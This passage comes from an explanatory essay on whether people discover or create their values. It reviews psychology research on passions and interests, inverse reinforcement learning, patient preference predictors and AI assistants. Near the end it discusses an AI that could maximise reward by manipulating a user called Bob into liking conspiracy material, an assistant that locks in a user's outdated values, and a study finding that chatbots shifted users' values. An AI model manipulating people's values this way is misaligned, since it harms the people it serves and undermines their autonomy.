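Only two of the experiments checked whether the change lasted. One was the experiment with the four-week result. In the other, Hirose asked people to imagine how pleased they would be to achieve each value, and they gave higher ratings immediately afterwards. After three months, the increase remained only for protecting the environment, social justice and social order. Russo and colleagues suspect that Japanese politics at the time may have reinforced the last two. They also warn that journals may not have published failed experiments. A student who has just written an essay praising kindness also has an obvious reason to give it a higher rating, though this is less likely to explain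 a difference four weeks later.

Sometimes asking people a question was enough to change the values they expressed. After Maio and Olson asked students why concern for others was important or unimportant to them, the students rated it as more important. This may be because people hold such values as *truisms*, which everyone around them accepts and which they have rarely had to defend, so they are still working out what they think. In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, Baron and Leshner (2000) studied people who said that certain things must never be traded for others, such as that no economic gain could justify clear-cutting an old forest. Asking them to think of counterexamples somewhat weakened this conviction.

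All these questions made people think about reasons or feelings, not just give a rating. Giving ratings alone seems to do little to settle people's answers. If it did more, the correlations between neighbouring waves of the adult panel should have risen over the years, but they stayed between .53 and .55.

### Stored priorities and improvised answers

A person's broad priorities are most like stored facts, especially the ones they rank highest and have lived by for years. Exact trade-offs, prices and judgments about unfamiliar cases are more like answers people construct when asked. The same person can show both patterns, as an online experiment in Russo and colleagues' review illustrates. Participants considered situations in which protecting the environment conflicted with economic gain. The importance they gave each value varied with the details of the situation, except among people who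 rated the two values as equally important.

Familiarity can turn an improvised answer into a stored one. In her first term, Ana may have had to think hard about whether to give up her lunch break for a pupil who was falling behind. After ten years she knows what she will do. But even a very steady value may not be one she discovered. She could construct her answer afresh whenever someone asked and still give the same one for decades, as long as her temperament, friends and job stayed the same.

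A value can also be stable *because* somebody made it. If Ana decided that teaching would come before music, and has gone back to the classroom every September since, her answers will be very consistent. Clara's answers about her devotion to her husband might be just as consistent, though her parents' punishments produced that devotion. We can infer from stability only that a value has lasted since the first measurement, not how the person came to have it or whether the thing is worth valuing.

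Unstable answers are poor evidence that a person had no value to discover. An unreliable thermometer gives different readings even when the patient's temperature stays the same. Asking a teacher, Ana, about her priorities in several ways that would push her in different directions is more informative. If she puts her pupils ahead of her salary when she chooses between contracts, names a sum, and recalls what she has turned down, the ranking probably doesn't come from the questions. She would then have good reason to think that the ranking is hers now, but she might have formed it the first time someone made her choose.

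## What follows from believing that passions are found

Ana's opinion about whether people find or develop their passions could affect what she comes to value. Suppose her first November at the school is dull. If she thinks people find their passions, she may decide that teaching isn't hers and go back to law. She may stay long enough to start to care about teaching if she thinks people develop them. Her opinion could have this effect even if it is false.

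Psychologists call such beliefs *implicit theories*, because people often hold them without putting them into words. People with a *fixed theory* of interest believe that interests are inherent and hardly change, while people with a *growth theory* believe that interests develop with time and effort. Being interested in something is much less than valuing it, but someone who drops a subject after a week is unlikely to build a life around it.

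### Five studies of interest

*Implicit Theories of Interest* (O'Keefe, Dweck and Walton, 2018) reported five studies. They had 470 participants in total, according to Stanford University's *Instead of ‘finding your passion,’ try developing it, Stanford scholars say*.

In the first study, students who saw themselves as either "techies" or arts and humanities people read one article from each area. Those who leaned towards a fixed theory were less interested in the article from outside their own area, and the second study found the same pattern. These students may have believed that interests are fixed *because* their own were narrow. To test this, the third study induced a fixed theory in some people and a growth theory in others. The fixed theory again reduced interest in the unfamiliar area, so the belief itself seems to have an effect.

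In the fourth study, people with a fixed theory were more likely to expect limitless motivation once they had found a passion, and less likely to expect difficulties.

In the fifth study, the researchers again induced one theory or the other, then showed students an entertaining video about black holes and the origin of the universe. Most were fascinated. The students then read a difficult scientific article on the same topic, and within minutes they lost much of their excitement, with a significantly larger drop in the fixed-theory group. The researchers suggest that these students took the difficulty as a sign that black holes weren't their interest. That makes sense if, as in the fourth study, they expected a real passion to keep them motivated.

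The third and fifth studies are the most informative, because the researchers controlled which theory people were led to accept. But both studies measured reactions to articles during a single session, and a student who got bored with black holes then might still read about them months later.

### What the questionnaire measures

*Can You Develop New Interests?* (2021) criticises the questionnaire that O'Keefe and his colleagues used to find out which theory people held. One item states that a person's core interests "won't really change", and people understood "change" in different ways. A painter who expects to love painting all her life would seem to hold a fixed theory, even if she thinks she could come to love mathematics as well. Another painter might think he could switch from oils to watercolours but could never enjoy mathematics, and he would seem to hold a growth theory.

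The paper's author reworded the items to ask about developing *different* interests and gave them to 82 graduate students in Singapore. Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of how consistently people answer related items, was 0.69 for the four items, just below the usual minimum. The new wording and the Singaporean sample can't be the whole problem, because the original items had an alpha of only 0.47 with online participants in the United States and India, compared with 0.77 in the 2018 data.

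The answers also fitted two separate beliefs better than a single scale running from fixed to growth, even in the 2018 data. Among the Singaporean students, agreeing that interests are fixed and agreeing that they can grow correlated at only −0.42, so a fair number of people must have accepted both to some extent. Some of them may just tend to agree with questionnaire statements, as the author acknowledges. But holding both beliefs is reasonable, since someone could think that she was always going to love painting but had to work at loving mathematics.

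This criticism mainly affects the studies that measured people's theories. It matters less for studies that induced a theory, though it leaves some doubt about exactly which belief they induced.

### Half an hour before term starts

O'Keefe and E. J. Horberg, working with Dweck and Walton, then tried to change students' theories outside the laboratory. Yale-NUS College's *A growth-mindset intervention boosts interest in math and science* (2023) describes experiments in which new liberal arts students in Singapore spent 30 minutes reading and writing about how interests develop, while a control group learned study skills. Progress Focused's *Growth mindset intervention increases interest in math and science* (2023) gives the sample sizes as 175 for a pilot and 580 for a randomised field experiment. Among students who hadn't thought of themselves as maths and science people, those who had learned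 about interests ended the year more interested in their compulsory maths and science courses than the control group, and got better grades in them.

The team later tried the reverse with science students at a Singapore school that had begun giving the arts equal weight. The University of Exeter's *Science students develop interest in arts following brief intervention* reports that, seven months later, students who had learned about interests identified more strongly with the arts than the control group did, and were still just as keen on science. They also felt more strongly that they belonged at the school. The effect on grades was only indirect, in that students who felt they belonged tended to do better.

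These results are more impressive than those of the short black hole study, because they lasted for months and involved courses that students had to take. It is less clear that the belief about interests produced them. The liberal arts students also read about the benefits of developing new interests, and the science students read encouraging stories from older pupils. Either could make someone try harder in an unfamiliar subject, whatever they believed about where interests come from. The researchers say that the liberal arts students got better grades because they had become more interested, but good grades early in the year can also make a student more interested later.

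Broader research on growth mindsets also gives reason for caution. Macnamara and Burgoyne (2023) report that 94% of the growth-mindset interventions they reviewed had confounds, meaning the groups differed in some other way that could explain the result. Better studies were less likely to find a benefit, and researchers with a known financial incentive were two and a half times as likely to report one. Their review covers growth mindsets in general, not just those about interest, so it doesn't show that the Singapore results are wrong.

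An independent team got a less encouraging result with children. In *What makes a role model motivating for young girls?* (2024), Gladstone, Tallberg and colleagues played 205 girls aged five to eight an interview with "Elizabeth P.", an urban ecologist. Some heard that she had always been interested in the plants and animals near her home, and others that she had become interested in ecology after exploring different topics. The two groups did not detectably differ in how much they wanted to be urban ecologists. Girls of colour, but not the other girls, were more interested if she said she had worked to develop her ability.

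The study could easily have missed a small effect. The girls may also have believed the account of how Elizabeth's interests grew without concluding anything about their own. Still, the study suggests that just hearing about someone who developed a passion may have little effect, at least at that age.

### Finding the right job or growing into it

Patricia Chen, Phoebe Ellsworth and Norbert Schwarz studied similar beliefs about work in *Finding a Fit or Developing It* (2015). *Fit theorists* think that passion for work comes from finding the right line of work, and *develop theorists* think that it grows over time. ERE's *Job Passion Isn’t What We’ve All Been Told* quotes the researchers as saying that most Americans hold the fit view.

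The two groups look for different things in a job. Develop theorists expect to grow more passionate about work they don't enjoy at first, so they are more willing to choose a job for its pay. Fit theorists want to enjoy the work from the start. Chen explains in USC Dornsife's *Fulfillment at Work* that they are likely to decide a job doesn't suit them if they don't enjoy it right away.

Fit theorists don't seem to end up disappointed. According to the World Economic Forum's *Why you don’t have to find the perfect job fit* (2015), they were more likely than the other group to say their job had suited them well initially. By the time of the survey, both groups were about equally passionate and satisfied, felt equally successful and earned similar incomes.

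A fit theorist may keep leaving dull jobs until she finds one she likes, while a develop theorist may stay in a dull job until she comes to like it. A survey of people in their current jobs would find both of them content, but it could miss what came before, such as five career changes or ten years in the wrong career. Schwarz also warned that researchers don't yet know how someone could develop a passion for a job they despise or fear, and advised against applying the findings without further testing.

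The belief might therefore affect which values Ana ends up with more than whether she ends up with any. If she had been a fit theorist, she might have left teaching for medicine that November and been just as happy there.

Chen later studied what people do when their passion is low. In *Fanning the Flames of Passion*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021) surveyed 309 third- and fourth-year students at an American university. Most said they had become more passionate about their main subject since starting it. The most common explanation was getting to know the subject better, followed by the influence of teachers, friends or surroundings. Students who believed more strongly that passion develops mentioned more of what the researchers call *cultivation strategies*, and students who mentioned more of these strategies reported a larger increase in passion.

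This is weak evidence that the strategies worked. The researchers looked for strategies in the explanations of students whose passion had increased, which may have created part of the link between the strategies and increased passion. Some of the explanations also fit discovery at least as well as cultivation. One student wrote that learning more had made them realise "how much I enjoyed it", and the researchers counted this as building familiarity.

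Two experiments in the same paper provide better evidence about the belief itself. The researchers persuaded some students that passion develops and others that it is found through fit. The first group intended to use more cultivation strategies than the second, and some of the effects lasted up to a year. But these were intentions, and a student who intends to find an inspiring mentor may not look for one.

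### Discovering or creating oneself

People also have beliefs about whether they discover or create their true selves. In *To Discover or to Create*, Schlegel, Vess and Arndt (2012) asked 311 American students how much they agreed with each description. On a six-point scale, the average was 4.81 for discovery and 3.62 for creation. Students who agreed with one were slightly more likely to agree with the other, so they didn't treat the two as incompatible.

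The researchers then asked 75 students and 173 university employees to list words describing who they really were, and to rate how easy this was. They also measured how meaningful people found their lives. People who found the task easier also found their lives more meaningful, but only if they strongly believed in discovery. People who believed in discovery also tended to find their lives more meaningful overall, while believing in creation had little or no connection with meaning.

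Schlegel and colleagues suggest that a true self can guide people only if they think it is real, and that the idea of discovery makes it seem real. Believing that she *found* the teacher in herself may reassure Ana that her choice wasn't arbitrary. But causation could run the other way, since someone who is happy with how life has gone may look back and describe the path they took as a discovery. Bench, Schlegel and colleagues (2015), in *Thinking about Change in the Self and Others*, found that the more positively people judge a change, the more likely they are to see it as self-discovery, which fits the bias in how people attribute changes to the true self.

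The researchers tried to test causation by asking people to write about how they had either discovered or created their true selves. Students who wrote about discovery reported more meaning in life, but the employees showed no such difference. So there is no firm evidence that coming to believe in discovery makes life more meaningful.

These findings link believing that the self is there to be found with a sense of meaning, whereas O'Keefe's show that believing interests are there to be found narrows them. The two results need not conflict, because a person could hold one belief without the other. Ana could think that she discovered her love of teaching and also that she could learn to love statistics. Schlegel and colleagues notice a similar tension, pointing out that if people discover the self, it is probably hard to change, and that believing one's personality is fixed can be harmful,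 particularly after criticism.

### Harmful beliefs that may be true

Suppose two prospectors are looking for gold. One thinks gold always lies near the surface, and gives up after digging a foot. The other expects to dig for weeks, and finds some. The second prospector's belief served him better, but his digging didn't create the gold.

Experiments can show that people who believe passions are found explore less and give up sooner, but they can't show that the belief is false. The harmful belief in the black hole study was probably that a real passion never feels like hard work, which a detection view doesn't imply. Frankfurt thinks that what people love is a fact about them that they can easily get wrong. Someone who agreed with him would have good reason to read a second article about black holes before deciding whether they love the subject.

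The Singapore experiments come closer to testing the belief itself. If students who disliked mathematics really came to enjoy it, interests aren't completely fixed. But the students may have uncovered a dormant liking, of the kind Simonson describes, instead of acquiring a new one. Researchers could investigate this by giving students unfamiliar puzzles before the module and noting who enjoyed them. If only those students later warmed to mathematics, the module probably helped them discover an existing liking, but if the others warmed to it just as much, it probably helped them develop a new one.

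A helpful belief can also be false. Rivera, Christy and colleagues point out in *Understanding the Relationship Between Perceived Authenticity and Well-Being* (2019) that many traditions connect authenticity with well-being, despite serious arguments that people can't know their true selves or don't have them. Feeling authentic might do Ana good even if those arguments are right.

Believing that one can change does not always lead to change, either. *The Development of Intellect in Emerging Adults* followed young people over time. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, the trait of intellect (roughly, engagement with ideas) increased more in those who thought personality was fixed than in those who thought it could change.

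However, believing that interests are fixed can keep them from changing, which then seems to confirm the belief. Suppose Ana's friend from the firm decides at 25 that he isn't a music person, and never goes to a concert or picks up an instrument. At 60 he still has no interest in music and takes this as proof that he was right, though he never tested whether an interest could develop.

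## How an AI infers values that are already there

Suppose Ana asks an AI system to help her think about the museum's job offer. To advise her well, it has to work out what she values. On a detection view, this is a kind of measurement. Ana already values teaching to some degree, and the AI's estimate of how much can be right or wrong. Because the AI is estimating her attitude, it could know exactly how much she values teaching without knowing how much teaching is worth.

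*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examined 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most didn't define values and relied heavily on preferences as a stand-in. Preferences are easier to measure, because people reveal them whenever they pick one thing over another. But Ana also reveals a preference when she picks the chair by the staff-room window, so an AI still has to work out which of her preferences express something she values.

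### Learning from choices

Computer scientists call the task of inferring a person's goals from their behaviour *inverse reinforcement learning*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program receives numerical rewards and learns to behave in ways that earn more of them. In the inverse version, the program observes behaviour and infers the rewards that would explain it.

People sometimes choose badly, so most methods allow for some error. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe the usual assumption, which is that people choose each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value:

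P(option) = exp(value of that option) ÷ the sum of exp(value) over all the options

"Value" here is just a number for how strongly the person favours an option. People usually pick the option they favour more, but they pick the other fairly often when the two values are close.

Suppose that on each of three Saturdays Ana can either help with a school trip or do a day's paid work for her old law firm. The AI starts with two equally likely hypotheses: teaching is worth one unit more to her than law, or law is worth one unit more than teaching. She picks the trip with probability e ÷ (e + 1), or about 0.73, if the first is true, and about 0.27 if the second is true. Each trip she picks multiplies the odds in favour of teaching by 0.73 ÷ 0.27, or about 2.7.

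| School trips chosen | Odds that she favours teaching | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 7.3 to 1 | 88% |
| 3 | 19.8 to 1 | 95% |

The AI becomes confident quickly only because of its assumptions. If Ana picked what she favoured just 55% of the time, three trips would raise the probability to only 65%. If she had promised at the start of term to help with all three, she made one choice, not three, and the AI should have stopped at 73%. She may also be avoiding a former boss, in which case neither hypothesis explains her trips, but the AI will still count each one as evidence for teaching.

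The model also treats mistakes as random, so that they cancel out over time, but Tom's might not. Suppose he values his family more than work but stays late at the office because of an exaggerated fear of losing his job. The AI would count each late evening as a choice in favour of work, and after a hundred of them it would be almost certain that he valued work more.

### Values and mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that data alone can't solve the problem, although a natural response is to collect more of it and give the AI a better model of human error. They divide a person into two parts. The *reward function* specifies how good each action is for the person in each situation. The *planner* turns the reward function into behaviour, and contains all the person's skill, bias and irrationality. An observer sees only the behaviour that the two produce together.

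Suppose an AI could predict perfectly what Ana would do in any situation. It would still have to choose between explanations such as these:

- Ana values teaching and pursues it fairly competently, with some ordinary human errors.
- Ana values doing exactly what she does at every moment, and never makes a mistake.
- Ana values nothing, and simply behaves this way.
- Ana hates everything that the first explanation says she values, and her planner is so perverse that she always pursues what she hates.

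All four explanations predict the same behaviour, so watching her for longer can't distinguish between them. Asking her doesn't help either, because her answer is more behaviour. The fourth explanation, for example, predicts that she will say she loves teaching.

When several hypotheses fit the data equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this doesn't work here. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that could specify both the reward function and the planner. Putting a minus sign in front of each of these turns the first explanation into the fourth and hardly lengthens the program. The second and third explanations need little more than a description of what Ana does. The first is probably longer than those two, because it also has to specify which of her actions are mistakes and how bad they are.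 Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last claim informally and present it as a conjecture, but even without it, the minus signs show that simplicity can't be used to distinguish love from hatred.

Nobody who knows Ana would take the fourth explanation seriously. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this is because people share *normative assumptions* about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, which they don't learn from observing behaviour alone. An AI needs some of these assumptions too. For example, it might assume that when people calmly and repeatedly say they regret something, it was probably a mistake.

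This is compatible with the detection view, since one of two explanations can be true even if no observation could tell them apart. But it means an AI can't infer Ana's values from her behaviour alone. Its estimate will depend partly on what its designers, or the people whose writing it learned from, count as a mistake.

Later researchers have made progress by adding assumptions. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) tries to estimate a person's biases, whereas standard methods assume that people choose optimally apart from random noise. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study people who choose badly at first and improve with practice, as Ana presumably did in her first year at the school. They make two different assumptions about how such a person learns. They prove that some methods of inferring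 preferences have guarantees, and that in other cases no guarantee is possible.

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, show how a bias can stay hidden. They model someone who repeatedly chooses between options and learns from the results, but misperceives some of those results. Suppose Ana is a teacher and half of her lessons go well. She recognises all the good lessons but mistakes 40% of the bad ones for good. She will then see 70% of her lessons as successes (0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5), and her choices will follow the same pattern as those of a teacher who judges lessons accurately and whose lessons go well 70% of the time. An AI that sees only the two teachers' choices, and not how their lessons go, can only guess which of them is biased.

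The result is more hopeful for *confirmation bias*, where people explain away more failures the surer they are. Someone with this bias may stick with the worse option forever, so even lifelong commitment is weak evidence that an option suits them. But Biechy and colleagues prove that an AI could expose the bias by arranging a long enough run of failures. An unbiased person would give up, and a biased person who was confident enough at the start would probably carry on. The same test can fail if the bias doesn't depend on what the person believes. Few teachers would agree to let an AI make their lessons fail, and a term of failures might also change what Ana values.

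### Asking people or watching them

An AI can learn about people from what they say as well as from what they do. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared the two in an online experiment, with 267 Americans in the final analysis. Participants first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. They then wrote instructions telling an AI how to choose for them, and could look back at their choices while they wrote. The AI's decisions could determine their bonus, so they had a reason to take care. Later they chose from 13 new but similar pairs. One copy of the language model Claude Opus 4.5 received a participant's first 13 choices, and another received the written instructions. Each copy then predicted the participant's later choices.

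The AI that saw the choices was right 74% of the time, compared with 71% for the AI that read the instructions and 65% for an AI with no information about the participant. Two past choices were enough to match the written instructions, provided they weren't easy ones that nearly everybody would make the same way.

Writing the instructions seems to be the difficult part. When Claude wrote them based on a participant's choices, an AI that followed them was right 73% of the time. Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for the participants' own.

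People were also poor judges of which method suited them. The AI that used their past choices predicted better for 46% of participants, the AI that used their instructions did so for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. The researchers asked everyone to pick one of the two AIs to act for them. Leaving out the ties, 56% picked the one that predicted them better, which is not significantly more than chance. Most picked the AI they expected to do at least as well as the other. But those who picked the one that used instructions were wrong, on average, about which was better, and those who picked the one that used past choices greatly overestimated its advantage.

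A lead of three percentage points is small, and the test itself may favour the AI that saw people's choices. Some participants preferred a sure sum to an 80% chance of a larger one, but preferred a 20% chance of the larger sum to a 25% chance of the smaller. The second pair is the first with both probabilities divided by four, so under the standard theory of rational choice the preference shouldn't flip. The advantage of using people's choices was greater the more often they showed patterns like this, and there was no significant difference among people who never did. If these patterns are mistakes, the AI that saw the choices did better partly because it learned to repeat them. Ellis and Huang accept that a person's true preferences may be unclear when their words and choices differ.

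Likewise, an AI that had seen Tom's calendar would predict that he will work late on Thursday, and it would probably be right. An AI that had only read his statement that family comes first would predict less accurately, but it might help him more if he is acting against his own values. Different AI systems may settle such conflicts differently. When Ellis and Huang gave AI models both kinds of information and the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude chose the lottery that fit the instructions 67% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time.

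### What each view would count as evidence

Philosophers who hold different detection views would want an AI to look at different evidence. If emotions detect worth, the AI should pay attention to what Ana feels, what the feeling is about and whether the beliefs behind it are true. It would learn very little from a heart-rate monitor. If the AI knew that Ruth had given her pupils the exam answers, it should have discounted Ana's admiration for Ruth, however intense. It should also find out about teaching itself, not only about Ana.

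On Frankfurt's account, the AI would look for the rare occasions when Ana finds she can't bring herself to do something. Under the choice model, the letter she couldn't send to the firm is one choice among many, so a few dozen small favours for former colleagues might outweigh it. Frankfurt would give her inability to send it far more weight, unless she would welcome being able to.

On Rogers's account, the AI should look at how Ana fares after she pursues a goal, especially whether pursuing it meets her needs. It might then recommend something she has never chosen or mentioned. This approach could also make the AI overconfident, as people are when they tell someone "this is who you really are."

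On all of these views, behaviour is evidence of something else, but it matters more directly on Scheffler's account of valuing. An AI using that account would need to compare Tom's statements with his calendar and his feelings. It might have to report that he is somewhere between valuing family and not valuing it, which a single number for "family" would not show.

Probably the best an AI can do is see how these kinds of evidence fit together. If Ana's feelings, her choices and the things she can't give up all suggest that she values teaching, it hardly matters which view is right. If they conflict, the AI has to assume which counts most.

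### Predicting what a patient would want

Doctors and families face this problem when a patient can't speak. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* opens with the case of S, a 26-year-old woman who suffers severe brain damage after a cardiac arrest. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on artificial nutrition. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about what she would have wanted.

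When a patient can't make a medical decision, relatives are expected to decide as the patient would have. But a review cited in Funer and Hempeler's *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026) found that relatives misjudged the patient's preferences in about a third of hypothetical cases. The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a statistical tool that would predict a patient's wishes from surveys of similar people. A more recent proposal would personalise the prediction by training a language model on the patient's own emails, posts and medical records.

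Some of its proposers defend the idea in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026), but say they haven't yet finished a detailed prototype. The closest test so far, *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), used simpler methods and survey data from 1,811 Swiss participants to predict whether someone would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used demographic data, another used the kind of data found in medical records, and a third used richer information about personal preferences. All three predicted better than the participants' partners did, with an accuracy of up to 70.6%. Such a model would be useful to a family with no other evidence of the patient's wishes, but it would still be wrong for about three in ten patients.

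Earp and colleagues also cite a study that used two-hour interviews to simulate 1,052 people. The simulations matched people's survey answers about 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. So if someone repeats 80% of her answers, a simulation at that level would match 68% of her original answers.

Such predictions are hard to check for the patients who need them, because those patients can't confirm or correct anything. Researchers have to test a predictor on healthy people's answers to hypothetical questions. But people are often bad at foreseeing what they would want, and Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp warn in *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) that using such forecasts to train or validate a model risks circularity. They discuss Hannah Jones, a British girl who refused a heart transplant. A predictor that got that answer right would have been wrong when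 she later accepted one. At 18, she said she was glad she had changed her mind.

A more basic objection is that there may be no preference to predict. *Patient participation in palliative care decisions*, an ethnographic study, found that most patients had no preferences about the treatment options before their consultations, and hadn't expected some of the decisions. Doctors and patients often formed a preference together as they talked.

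Earp and colleagues have a partial answer. They think a predictor should identify the treatment that best fits the patient's deeper values, rather than the decision the patient would actually have made. If a morbid fear of needles kept someone from agreeing to an intravenous drug, the predictor shouldn't treat the refusal as one of her values. (Frankfurt could agree, since the patient would presumably be glad to lose the fear.) Likewise, S may never have thought about feeding tubes and still have had values that bear on them.

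This works if her values clearly favour one option. But if S cared about staying alive for her husband and about never being wholly dependent on others, and had never ranked the two, there may be no fact about which treatment she would have wanted, just as Ana may have no exact price for smaller classes. If a predictor gives a 60% probability that S would refuse, she may have had a definite preference and left little evidence of it, or she may have had none. Her family needs to know which, so the predictor should describe the conflict between her values instead of reporting only a percentage.

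In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) argues that personalised patient preference predictors (P4s) face a dilemma. If a patient wrote something that reveals her wishes, her family should read it themselves, because training a model on it loses information about when she wrote it, to whom, and whether she was joking. If she wrote nothing relevant, the model will fall back on what other people tend to want while sounding like her. Marchegiani proposes a search tool that would find the relevant passages and show them word for word.

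The search tool is a good idea, but the dilemma overlooks that pieces of evidence can be informative together even if each reveals little, as with Ana's three Saturdays. S might have written hundreds of messages that each reveal a little about how she felt about illness and dependence, and a model could find a pattern in them that her family would miss. It could also cite the messages that support its prediction, so that her family could judge whether it had read too much into a joke.

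### Instructions as evidence and as decisions

If S had written an advance directive, her doctors would have had better evidence of her wishes. Funer and Hempeler argue that it would also have been more than evidence, quoting the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who call advance directives "*performative*, not merely evidentiary". By signing one, S would have made a decision about her treatment, much as someone who makes a promise takes on an obligation. Even an accurate prediction that she would have refused treatment does not mean that she made that decision.

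An AI assistant faces the same distinction whenever someone tells it what to do. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company's models should behave. An earlier explanation of it, *Our approach to the Model Spec*, said that models should follow a chain of command that included instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec in October 2026. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, says that models should serve what people value, within boundaries that OpenAI sets and subject to human oversight. It adds that models should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest signal of what people value.

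Calling instructions a signal fits a detection view, because a signal can misrepresent something that exists apart from it. Treating instructions this way is sensible when people express themselves badly, as Ellis and Huang's participants often did. Someone who asks an AI for the cheapest flight to Washington probably doesn't want to spend two nights in an airport on the way.

But an instruction can also settle what an assistant should do. Suppose Ana tells her assistant to accept the partnership at her old firm, and the assistant has inferred from the letter she once couldn't send that she cares more about teaching. It may well be right, and it should tell her what it has noticed and ask whether she is sure. If she says yes, it should send the acceptance, because she is entitled to make the decision even if she is wrong about what she values.

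## How an AI should proceed when its questions help to form the answer

When an assistant asks Ana whether she is sure, the question may change what she values. This could happen on any view of values, but if people create their values, an AI that prompts a choice or suggests a description helps create the values it is trying to infer.

The calculation about Ana's three Saturdays assumed that her values stayed the same throughout, and gave a 95% probability that she favoured teaching over law. Suppose instead that after the first school trip her AI assistant remarked that she seemed to be someone who puts her pupils first. Ana believed it, and from then on she favoured teaching by one unit. She would then pick each later trip with a probability of 0.73, whatever she had originally favoured. The later trips therefore give the AI no evidence about her original value, and the probability that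 she originally favoured teaching stays at 73%, as it was after the first trip.

The later trips may still be good evidence of what Ana values now. If the AI starts with even odds that she favoured teaching after the first Saturday, the other two trips raise the probability that she currently favours it to 88%. That is probably enough for planning next term, but much less useful if she wants to know whether she cared about teaching before the AI said anything. The AI also cannot tell from the trips alone whether its remark changed her, because she might have gone on all three either way.

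### Serving earlier values or later ones

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) introduced a formal model of this problem. The model builds on the *Markov decision process*, a standard model of an AI that acts step by step. A Markov decision process consists of a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads to each new state, and a reward for each step. The best plan has the highest expected total reward.

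Carroll and colleagues add the person's *cognitive state*, written θ, which includes everything that affects how they evaluate things, such as their beliefs and emotions. Each action can now change θ as well as the world, and each θ has its own reward function. The same action can therefore score well by the values a person had in March and badly by the values they have in June. Someone has to decide which values to use in calculating a total score.

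In one of their examples, an AI can repeatedly show conspiracy material to Bob, who dislikes it but would come to like it. If each step is scored by Bob's values at the time, the AI loses 100 points for the first showing and gains 100 for each one after that. Over three or more showings, its total score is higher if it turns him into a conspiracy theorist. Scoring every step by his *final* values is even worse, because it ignores his original objection.

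Scoring by Bob's *initial* values protects him only if he starts out disliking conspiracies. If he already believes in them, the AI will keep him believing and draw him back if he loses interest. This method can even lead people to reject the values it scores by. Derek, whom Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, wants above all to be a poet, but would hate the life once he had it. An AI that serves his original ambition will get him to become a poet and keep him at it, even though he is miserable throughout.

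Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find problems with all of them. The most cautious objective allows a plan only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of values the person could come to have. In Bob's case, only doing nothing meets that condition.

They also point out that the same mathematics can describe influence that looks welcome. Suppose an assistant had encouraged Ana to keep sitting in on her colleague's lessons until fractions interested her. Her scores could be exactly the same as Bob's, yet her change looks like what Callard calls aspiration. So nobody can tell good influence from bad from the change in scores alone.

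An AI also has to judge whether a person's values have changed. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) separates random variation in people's moral preferences from changes that come as they work out what they think. Ana, for example, might put her pupils first on Monday and her salary first on Friday. If she was tired on one of those days, the AI should probably average the two answers. If she spent the week thinking it over, the AI should give Friday's answer more weight.

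### An assistant with a long memory

An assistant that remembers Ana could hold her back without anyone intending it. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model an assistant that keeps a record of its user's values and updates it gradually. The user's values in turn move towards the record, because she relies on an assistant that acts on it. At each step:

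new record = record + λ × (her values − record)

new values = her values + α × (record − her values)

Here λ is how fast the assistant learns and α is how strongly it influences her. The full model adds random exploration, the influence of friends, and feedback from her surroundings.

Suppose Ana's record rates how much she values teaching at 2 out of 10, based on her years at the law firm, but the true figure has since risen to 6. If λ is 0.1 and α is 0.2, after one step the record rises to 2.4 and her own value falls to 5.2. If nothing else influenced her, the two would eventually meet at about 3.3, so she would lose most of what she had gained. She would lose less if the assistant learned faster.

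Tomašev and colleagues call the danger *value lock-in*. In their model, people use an assistant more when its record matches their values, even if both no longer fit the world around them. Ana might therefore see nothing wrong if an assistant had pulled her back to 3.3, because it would seem to understand her perfectly.

The pull towards the record is an assumption of this mathematical model. An assistant could use the same record to show Ana how much she had changed since she left the firm, which might encourage her to keep changing. Experiments are needed to find out whether real assistants influence people's values, and in which direction.

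### What talking to a chatbot changed

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 American adults to advise strangers on three real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in a city where one's partner doesn't want to live. After each dilemma, participants wrote their advice and answered a questionnaire based on Schwartz's values. Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 of them discussed it for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The researchers told the chatbots to act as a "thinking partner" and not to recommend anything or argue for any value. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations in the dilemma.

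Compared with the readers, people who had talked to a chatbot gave more importance to personal interests relative to social ones. The shift was 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, depending on the chatbot, and came mainly from *self-enhancement* (power and achievement). The chatbot users' concern for others hardly fell in absolute terms. By the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with an AI, the difference between the groups had almost disappeared, partly because the readers' scores had gradually risen.

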